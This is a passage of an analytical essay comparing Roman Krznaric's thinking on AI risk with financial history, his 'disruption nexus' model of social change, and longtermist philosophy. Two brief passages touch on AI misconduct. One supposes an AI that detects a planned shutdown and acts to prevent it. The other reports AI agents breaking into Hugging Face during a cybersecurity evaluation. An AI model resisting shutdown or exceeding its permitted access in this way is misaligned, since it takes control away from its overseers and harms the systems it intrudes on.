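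The Dutch record partly supports him. The Dutch East India Company sold shares to the public in 1602 and promised in its charter that investors could withdraw their money after ten years. The directors never honoured the promise, so anyone who wanted to leave had to find a buyer. By 1609 a former director, Isaac Le Maire, was leading a group that sold shares it did not own, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The authorities banned the practice in 1610, but traders continued it for decades.

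So financiers escaped their rules within eight years, but the crashes took longer to come. Tulip prices collapsed in 1637, but people traded bulbs mainly in taverns, and historians now doubt that many were ruined. The company's shares fell steeply in 1672 because France had invaded. The speculative crash that spread between Paris, London and Amsterdam came in 1720, more than a century after the first share sale. Marine insurance doesn't belong on Krznaric's list, because Italian merchants were already writing it in the 14th century and its purpose was to contain risk.

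Even with those corrections, the comparison holds in several ways. Most clearly, people can lose control of a system that has no mind of its own. The chapter *Capital, Will, and Artificial Intelligence*, from Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer's book *Why We Fear AI* (2025), describes company directors who seem to be in charge but are not free to want anything except profit, because their companies do worse in the market and their share prices fall if they do. An AI company that would like to slow down, but fears that a rival won't, is in much the same position. The comparison also holds for contagion, since a bank's failure spreads through its creditors and a flaw in a widely used AI model could reach every business that relies on it.

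Finance also shows the risk of regulating late. The United States created its federal securities regulator in 1934, five years after the Wall Street Crash. But early rules are not always better. Britain's Parliament passed the Bubble Act in June 1720, before that year's crash, and the South Sea Company supported it because it would hold back competing companies. AI companies that help write their own rules could have the same motive.

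### What the comparison leaves out

The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly had already compared financial markets to AI in *WTF?* (2017), describing them as a machine that resists human control and is on its way to becoming a rogue AI. But he added that the market "is not yet intelligent or autonomous" and still depends on people. That makes a large difference to the question of control. A market has no plan, it stops if traders stop trading, and human lobbyists have to resist any regulator who threatens it. An AI system that pursued a goal of its own might detect that its operators were about to switch it off and act to prevent them.

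Researchers use *alignment* to mean the task of making an AI system's goals match what people want from it. Krznaric does not mention alignment when he explains the comparison to Roell. He calls loss of control "one of the potential risks of AI", but he doesn't say how it would happen, how likely it is or whether people could recover from it. His chapter title shows that he takes the problem seriously, but not that he accepts any particular account of machines that deceive or overpower their makers.

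The comparison is weakest on recovery. Financial systems have crashed many times over four hundred years, and societies have usually rebuilt them with better rules. That history is a poor guide to a technology whose first disastrous failure might be permanent. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of disastrous failure each year. People who can recover should expect about one failure a century and can learn from each, but if a single failure is permanent, their chance of getting through the century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

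Capitalism has also done permanent harm. In 1621 the Dutch East India Company conquered the Banda Islands, then the world's source of nutmeg, and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the about 15,000 inhabitants. Its shareholders in Amsterdam did not need to wish the islanders harm for this to happen. They had funded a company that sought a monopoly on the other side of the world, with its own soldiers and very little supervision. That seems a closer parallel to the worst fears about AI than any stock market crash, although here too people gave the orders.

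Krznaric's remedies are political. In *History for Tomorrow* he looks to "social innovations", meaning new ways of organising and acting together, and draws on the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, who uses colonial history to study racial bias in AI. Speaking to Ara in February 2026, he asked who would make those who grow rich from AI share the money fairly, and answered that they certainly wouldn't do it themselves. Asked whom from the past he would invite to discuss the present, he chose 19th-century trade unions, whose members risked prison or death to stand up to factory owners.

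Krznaric compares AI with capitalism, so unions are a natural remedy for him to choose, but they may be the one that transfers least well to AI. A strike works because the owner needs the workers. If AI can do their work, the owner needs them less, and strikes become less effective just when workers want to use them. Krznaric sees a related difficulty in that delivery drivers do not share a workplace as miners did. Workers would then have to rely more on votes and laws. Krznaric would turn Britain's House of Lords into a rotating citizens' assembly, which could at least consider AI whether or not workers went on strike.

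In his other interview that month, *Mirar al pasado puede ayudar a orientarnos en este presente turbulento* (Palomeque, 2026), he said that everything from Trump and Greenland to the ecological emergency and AI is coming at us too fast. The interviewer, not Krznaric, called AI's advance "terrifying". In both interviews Krznaric treats AI as one of several upheavals, and his specific complaint is about who will get the money.

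### The disruption nexus

Krznaric's account of how societies change quickly applies, in principle, to any of these threats. In *The disruption nexus*, an essay drawn from *History for Tomorrow*, he says he once expected a few climate disasters close together to prompt governments to act. He came to think he was wrong, because most crises change very little. He then looked for what leads governments to act boldly and identified four conditions.

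War is the most common condition under which governments take drastic action. During the Second World War, the United States banned the manufacture of private cars and raised its top rate of income tax to 94%. Disasters can also prompt such action. The Dutch government had left plans for sea defences unused, but after floods killed almost 2,000 people in 1953, it built defences that cost the equivalent of 20% of a year's national output. Revolutions can do the same, and Krznaric's example is Cuba, where volunteers cut illiteracy from 24% to 4% within a year. Climate change doesn't fit any of these conditions well, so he puts his hope in a fourth, which he calls disruption.

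In an interview carried by the American radio station KSJD (2024), Krznaric said that disruption requires three things at once, which he described as the corners of a triangle: a crisis, a disruptive movement that takes to the streets and amplifies it, and powerful new ideas. Movements make a crisis feel urgent, the crisis makes people receptive to new ideas, and the ideas inspire the movements.

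His main case is the abolition of slavery in British colonies. Campaigners had spent decades holding meetings and distributing pamphlets. In 1831, more than 20,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose up and set fire to over 200 plantations. The British government feared losing the island, and Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833. In Finland, women held more than 200 protests around the general strike of 1905 and won the vote the next year. His example of failure is the financial crash of 2008. It produced a crisis and the Occupy movement but, in his view, no unifying ideas, and the banks survived much as before.

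The model is a helpful corrective to the belief that things must get worse before they get better, but it is hard to test. Krznaric counts the Jamaican revolt as the movement, but it was also the crisis that frightened the government, and the model's three elements are easier to find if one event can count as two. Reformers in 2008 also had ideas, such as breaking up the largest banks. And he explains the failure of American peace activists to stop the Vietnam War by saying that the existing system was too entrenched, which could explain almost any failure. To show that the combination matters, he would need to select crises without knowing how they ended and then see which led to change.

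Krznaric is modest about this model. He quotes the statistician George Box's remark that "all models are wrong, but some are useful", and says only that change is most likely when all three elements are present. In the introduction to *History for Tomorrow* he denies advocating any particular model of historical change, although the book contains a diagram of this one. He also warns that a crisis can lead to change for the worse, as when the Great Depression helped fascism to rise in Germany and Italy. Germany is a fair example, but Mussolini took power in Italy in 1922, before the Depression began.

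### Would it work for AI?

The essay lists "AI risk" among the threats in its opening paragraph and then applies the model to climate change. Any implication for AI in 2026 is therefore an inference from the model rather than Krznaric's stated view. The blogger kasperbenjamin takes the model's crises to include technological ones, so AI could qualify.

Some incidents might serve as a crisis. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. There are also ideas for regulation, including three major proposals before the US Congress that the news outlet Transformer described in early December. Each would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models, but none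 had become law.

The disruptive movement that Krznaric's model requires is harder to find. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but people who tell a pollster they are worried may never go to a protest. The July break-in also didn't disrupt legislators' work the way the Great Stink of 1858 did, when MPs could not sit in their committee rooms.

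The model also has a difficulty with AI that more protest would not solve, because it treats a crisis as essential to change. Yet Krznaric says of climate change that prevention is "the only safe option", and warns that people who hope for a string of crises "are playing with fire". An AI failure that people can survive might bring about change if it alarmed them enough to act, but a permanent loss of control would leave nobody able to pass the law.

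## How his view compares with effective-altruist longtermism

Longtermists worry most about disasters that nobody would survive to learn from, and such disasters are hard to fit into Krznaric's account of social change. He appears to have written little about longtermists. His blog posts up to July 2024 do not mention Toby Ord, Nick Bostrom or William MacAskill, the best-known longtermist philosophers. When EU Scream interviewed him that September, its producers raised the question of how to keep concern for future generations separate from longtermism and from Sam Bankman-Fried, the jailed cryptocurrency founder who had funded longtermist projects. Krznaric uses "long-termism" to mean long-range planning of any sort, including North Korea's. Any comparison therefore has to rest on the arguments that each side has published.

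### The longtermist argument

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, argues that future people matter morally, that there may be vast numbers of them, and that we can affect how well their lives go. He calculates that if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, about a million years, and stays at roughly its present size, future people will outnumber us by ten thousand to one.

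The claim that we can affect future people's lives needs the most defence, because the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. Longtermists therefore look for events whose effects would not fade, and extinction is the clearest example. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, traces the reasoning to Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than that between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might flourish for a very long time. The same reasoning applies to a tyranny that used AI to make itself permanent.

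Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defend the strong version in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are near-best for the far future, and most of their benefit comes from their effects on it. They also argue that we ought to choose such options, because other duties usually give way when the stakes are high enough. They assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending on AI safety would cut existential risk by at least one in 100,000. With 100 trillion future lives, the lowest of their three estimates, every $100 of that spending would be worth 100 lives, compared with their estimate of 0.025 lives for $100 spent on malaria nets.

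In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord, another Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, estimated the risks of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
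| All risks, including some not listed here | 1 in 6 |

These are one philosopher's considered judgements, and nobody can check them against a record of past extinctions. Muñoz-Sueiro notes in *Longtermism* that critics have faulted the philosopher's methods.

More recently, MacAskill has put somewhat less emphasis on extinction. In his essay series *Better Futures* (2025), he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10% of the value it could. The risk of extinction would reduce the expected value of the future by 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best possible future, while falling short after surviving would reduce it by 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. On those figures, improving the future matters far more than preventing extinction. That brings MacAskill closer to Krznaric, whose transcendent goal is also about what kind of society should last.

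### Shared premises

Krznaric shares most of longtermists' starting premises. In his Scales argument, he gives future people's wellbeing equal weight and considers how many of them there may be. MacAskill uses an example similar to Krznaric's bomb on a train, in which a hiker drops a glass bottle on a path. He argues that the hiker should clear it up whether a child would cut herself on it next week or in a hundred years. Both say that future people have no vote. MacAskill calls them a "silent majority", and Krznaric called them "futureholders" on the FUTURES Podcast. MacAskill also cites the Iroquois rule of considering later generations, which Krznaric often draws on.

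They even agree about some institutions. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), Tyler John and MacAskill proposed citizens' assemblies on the future, official statements of how new laws would affect posterity and, eventually, a legislative chamber to represent future generations. Krznaric would replace the House of Lords with a very similar chamber.

The two sides differ more in how they reason from these premises. Longtermists mostly use expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* describes this as one of the tools Bostrom shared with the founders of effective altruism. Krznaric relies more on justice and on the wish to leave a good legacy.

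But one of Ord's reasons for protecting humanity is that we owe it to earlier generations to carry on what they began, which resembles Krznaric's Baton. Ord draws on Edmund Burke, the 18th-century politician who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Krznaric told FUTURES Podcast that he considers Burke "ultra conservative", although *whakapapa*, a concept he uses himself, connects the same three groups. A reviewer of *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books thought Ord still had not fully explained why humanity's disappearance should matter to people alive now. Krznaric's emphasis on legacy gives at least part of an answer, since many people want the things they care about to continue after they die.

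### One million pounds

Krznaric's premise about numbers can favour preventing extinction over saving lives today, as an example with invented costs and effects shows. Suppose that spending £1 million on research cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Krznaric counts 6.75 trillion future people, so the expected gain is 6.75 trillion ÷ 1 billion, or 6,750 lives. If a health charity can save a life for £4,000, the same money would save 250 people today, so the expected gain from the research is 27 times as large.

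Krznaric adds up lives in the Scales and names no probability below which a benefit stops counting, so he does not reject this result on either ground. He also takes uncertain harms very seriously. He opposes large-scale experiments to cool the climate because they might stop the Asian monsoon, and he says we have no right to impose such a risk on future generations. But he never multiplies the number of future people by a small chance of saving them.

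If Krznaric wanted to stop adding up lives, he could turn to the philosopher John Taurek. In Taurek's best-known example, a supply of medicine can save either five people or one man, David, who needs all of it. Taurek denied that saving the five would be better overall. It would be better for each of them and worse for David, and he thought the total didn't matter from any further point of view. Moreno concludes that someone who agrees with Taurek should focus on the near to medium term, because a project to prevent extinction gives any particular person so small a chance of benefit. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, likewise argues that longtermist projects give future people only "extremely weak claims" to our help. Taurek's position would suit Krznaric's language of justice, which is about what we owe to each person. But Krznaric would have to give up the Scales and reject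 what most people believe, that five deaths are worse than one.

Ignoring tiny probabilities creates a different problem. Each protester on a climate march has a tiny chance of changing the law, and if they all stayed at home for that reason, the movements Krznaric relies on would collapse. Longtermists can make the same point about research. One donor's £1 million may hardly alter the risk of extinction, but a serious effort by many governments could alter it a lot.

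Krznaric has a better reply, because the 6,750 are people who would be born only if humanity survived. Many people believe that we should make people's lives go well but have no duty to make more people, a view philosophers call the intuition of neutrality. Krznaric's arguments mostly fit it. The Arrow is a reason for an archer not to shoot whoever may be in the wood, not a reason to fill the wood with people. MacAskill argues against neutrality, partly because it is hard to explain why a miserable life counts against creating someone if a happy one counts for nothing. If Krznaric accepted neutrality, he would also need a separate reason to care about extinction. His wish to see the chain of generations continue could be that reason, and it wouldn't make the end of humanity billions of times worse than any other disaster.

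The arithmetic also poses a problem for longtermists, since it assumes that if humanity escapes the present danger it will survive for 50,000 years. Suppose instead that every later century carries a one-in-six risk of extinction. Humanity would then last about six more centuries on average, with 81 billion births at the rate that Krznaric assumes. The research would be worth only 81 expected lives, and the health charity would do more good. The philosopher David Thorstad has developed this objection in detail. Ord, as his title *The Precipice* suggests, thinks humanity is passing through a dangerous period and can reach a much safer one. The case for putting the prevention of extinction first thus depends heavily on whether today's dangers are temporary, and nobody has good evidence about how safe humanity will be in the year 3000.

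### Centuries, climates and climbers

Moreno contrasts Krznaric's hundred-year horizon with the thousands or even billions of years that Greaves and MacAskill consider, and says Krznaric's thinking "can almost be viewed as presentist". That is a little harsh, because Krznaric proposes a hundred years as a minimum, and his population figures cover 50,000 years. In practice, though, he often asks for less, as when he urged British MPs at a 2020 briefing to look 30 or 50 years ahead. Greaves and MacAskill define the far future as starting roughly a century from now, where Krznaric's minimum ends. In a 2019 draft they said that we could often ignore an action's effects over the first hundred or even thousand years when first assessing it, but they dropped that sentence from the 2021 version.

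The difference in horizon explains much of the disagreement about risk. Krznaric puts the ecological crisis first, while Ord thinks AI is a hundred times likelier than climate change to cause an existential catastrophe. Ord's ranking counts only catastrophes from which humanity would not recover, so climate change could rank low and still do great harm. Krznaric would see a flood that drives millions from their homes as a terrible injustice, but it would barely affect Ord's estimates. Bostrom once described even a temporary global collapse of civilisation as a small misstep in the long view, whereas Krznaric's Breakdown path treats such a collapse as the thing to avoid. *The Good Ancestor* also describes existential risks as "low-probability but high-impact events", which hardly fits Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten risk from AI.

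Krznaric and MacAskill disagree more about growth. Krznaric wants rich countries to stop pursuing it, and in his mountaineering analogy the climber takes care of the base camp first. MacAskill compares civilisation to a climber halfway up a cliff without a rope, who would only tire by staying still and is safest continuing to the top. A civilisation that stops developing, he argues, could remain stuck with dangerous weapons and polluting fuels, without the technology to protect itself.

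Krznaric's image suits resources such as forests and fish stocks, which people can exhaust by growing too fast, while MacAskill's suits problems such as clean energy, which people solve by inventing something. Neither helps much with AI, because the invention is itself the danger. Ecological critics object to MacAskill's whole attitude to quantity. *What We Owe the Future* includes the line "more of a good thing is better", and *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* links that principle to consumerism. Krznaric's ideal of thriving in balance avoids this criticism, although his Scales argument also depends on the idea that more people count for more.

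They also disagree about changing human beings. Krznaric said on the FUTURES Podcast that some enhancement is probably inevitable, but he feared that the rich would buy it first and then treat everyone else as inferior, as colonisers treated their subjects. Bostrom has suggested that humans may need to transform their biology to avoid existential catastrophe.

### Choosing what to do

Longtermists can fairly object that Krznaric offers no method for setting priorities. His six ways of thinking would support planting a forest, building a sewer or monitoring a laboratory, but a government with money for only one of these couldn't use them to choose. MacAskill suggests asking how much difference a change makes while it lasts, how long it will last, and whether it would have happened anyway.

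These questions improve Krznaric's own examples. London's sewers made an enormous difference and have lasted over 150 years, but another engineer would almost certainly have built sewers after the Great Stink if Bazalgette had not. His distinctive contribution was the spare capacity, so that is what a planner should copy. But the questions are harder to answer in advance, and a method that depends on guesses about the next million years can look more exact than it is.

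Krznaric favors protest movements and democratic reform as means of change, while longtermists have put more of their effort into research, careers and donations. MacAskill co-founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on jobs that do good. This approach has an advantage when a danger is technical and few people work on it. For example, a few dozen well-funded specialists can do useful work on engineered viruses without first winning broad public support.

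But the two views overlap. The abolition of slavery is both MacAskill's main historical example of lasting moral change and Krznaric's main case for the disruption nexus. MacAskill stresses the Quakers and other campaigners who changed what people thought was acceptable, and argues that slavery might have survived much longer without them. Krznaric stresses the Jamaican rebels who frightened Parliament into acting. Both treat abolition as something people had to fight for, and it seems more likely that both groups mattered than that either would have succeeded alone.

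### Present injustice

The philosopher Alice Crary thinks longtermists have misunderstood such struggles. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) argues that longtermists divert attention from people suffering now and do not challenge the economic system that causes this suffering. She is especially angry about how they treat climate change. MacAskill's best guess is that some humans would survive 15 degrees of warming, and she finds it chilling to treat survival as the main question when people are already dying, disproportionately in poor and Indigenous communities.

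Crary criticises effective altruism's method as well as its priorities. Effective altruists assess wellbeing impartially, from what one philosopher called "the point of view of the universe". Crary replies that no one can recognise racism or colonial dispossession from that viewpoint, because these wrongs consist of particular relationships with particular histories. She adds that the method suits rich donors because it leaves out how they became rich. Before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had co-founded. Crary calls the suspected fraud a "sideshow" and would object to the arrangement even if all the money had been made honestly.

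Crary (2026) traces effective altruism's roots to online discussions of advanced AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill chose the name for their movement, and Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006. This history makes the movement's later focus on AI look less like a sudden change, but it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous.

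Effective altruists have replied that nothing in principle prevents them from evaluating campaigns for structural change. Crary says their detached method does prevent it. She is right that counting lives saved can miss an injustice, but she goes too far in claiming that the method can't detect injustice at all, because someone comparing outcomes can read history first, as MacAskill does with abolition. MacAskill also says that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business. Crary dismisses that as rhetoric because he then recommends donating to effective charities. This is the stronger part of her case, since a movement's funding is a more reliable sign of its priorities than the options its books allow for.

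Another worry is that an enormous future could justify terrible acts now. Crary says the reasoning would excuse actions that killed millions if they slightly reduced the risk of extinction. Ord tells readers not to abandon integrity because the stakes are high, and MacAskill warns against harming people to get a better outcome. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* accepts many criticisms of Bostrom but argues that Ord, Greaves and MacAskill do not face the same problems. Ord's and MacAskill's rules are real constraints, but their effect depends on people following them even when the calculation favours breaking them.

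Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, does not put extinction first, and he doubts that we live at a uniquely important moment. He argues that helping people out of poverty and into education is as likely as almost anything else to improve the future, and worth doing even if it doesn't. Krznaric makes a similar argument when he says that today's children belong to the future too. But Moreno points out that it would be surprising if the best actions for people thousands of years from now were exactly the best ones for people alive today. This objection applies to Krznaric as much as to Singer.

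Most of Crary's complaints don't apply to Krznaric, because he wants a different economy and disruptive protest, and he counts Black Lives Matter among his "time rebels" because its members refuse to pass on the injustices of slavery. But her objection to letting the number of future people outweigh present problems applies directly to the Scales.

### The Long Now tradition

Krznaric belongs to a separate tradition that is older than the word "longtermism". Stewart Brand started the Long Now Foundation in 1996, while *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?* dates Bostrom's first paper on existential risk to 2002 and the word "longtermism" to 2017. Brand asked how to make long-term thinking "automatic and common instead of difficult and rare", and proposed doing so with a 10,000-year clock. The foundation writes years with five digits, so it gives the date of Krznaric's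 talk *Becoming a Better Ancestor* as 02020. Brand and his colleague Kevin Kelly asked him questions after the talk.

People in this tradition try to change how others imagine time but rarely calculate what the change is worth. Krznaric admires the artist Katie Paterson's Future Library, to which a famous writer contributes an unread book every year until 2114. The books will then be printed on paper from a forest planted outside Oslo. By an expected-value calculation, the money would probably be better spent elsewhere. Krznaric would reply that people must care about later generations before any calculation can persuade them to act. That is plausible, but he admits that two centuries of art about deep time have failed to defeat short-termism.

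The tradition has its own critics. Karpf, in *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, calls the clock a monument to "a profound failure of the imagination" about climate change and thinks the same criticism applies to longtermism. The clock's main funder is Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who put up an initial $42 million. Bastian (2024), in *Is Long-Term Thinking a Trap?*, calculates that an Amazon delivery driver would need at least 1,346 years to earn that much. Meanwhile, the company encourages instant purchases, employs warehouse staff on short contracts and charges sellers for storage in a way that leads them to have unsold goods destroyed. She calls this "chronowashing", by analogy with greenwashing, meaning a show of concern about time that hides exploitation.

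Bastian cites *The Good Ancestor* among works that refer to the clock, and her wider argument challenges the book's diagnosis. If companies do damage because they profit from it while other people suffer the harm, teaching them to think further ahead may change nothing. Krznaric's political proposals partly address her argument. He told FUTURES Podcast that governments should break up the big technology companies or put them under public or community ownership. But in the same conversation he called the clock "a secular altarpiece to a long-term thinking civilisation" without mentioning who was funding it.
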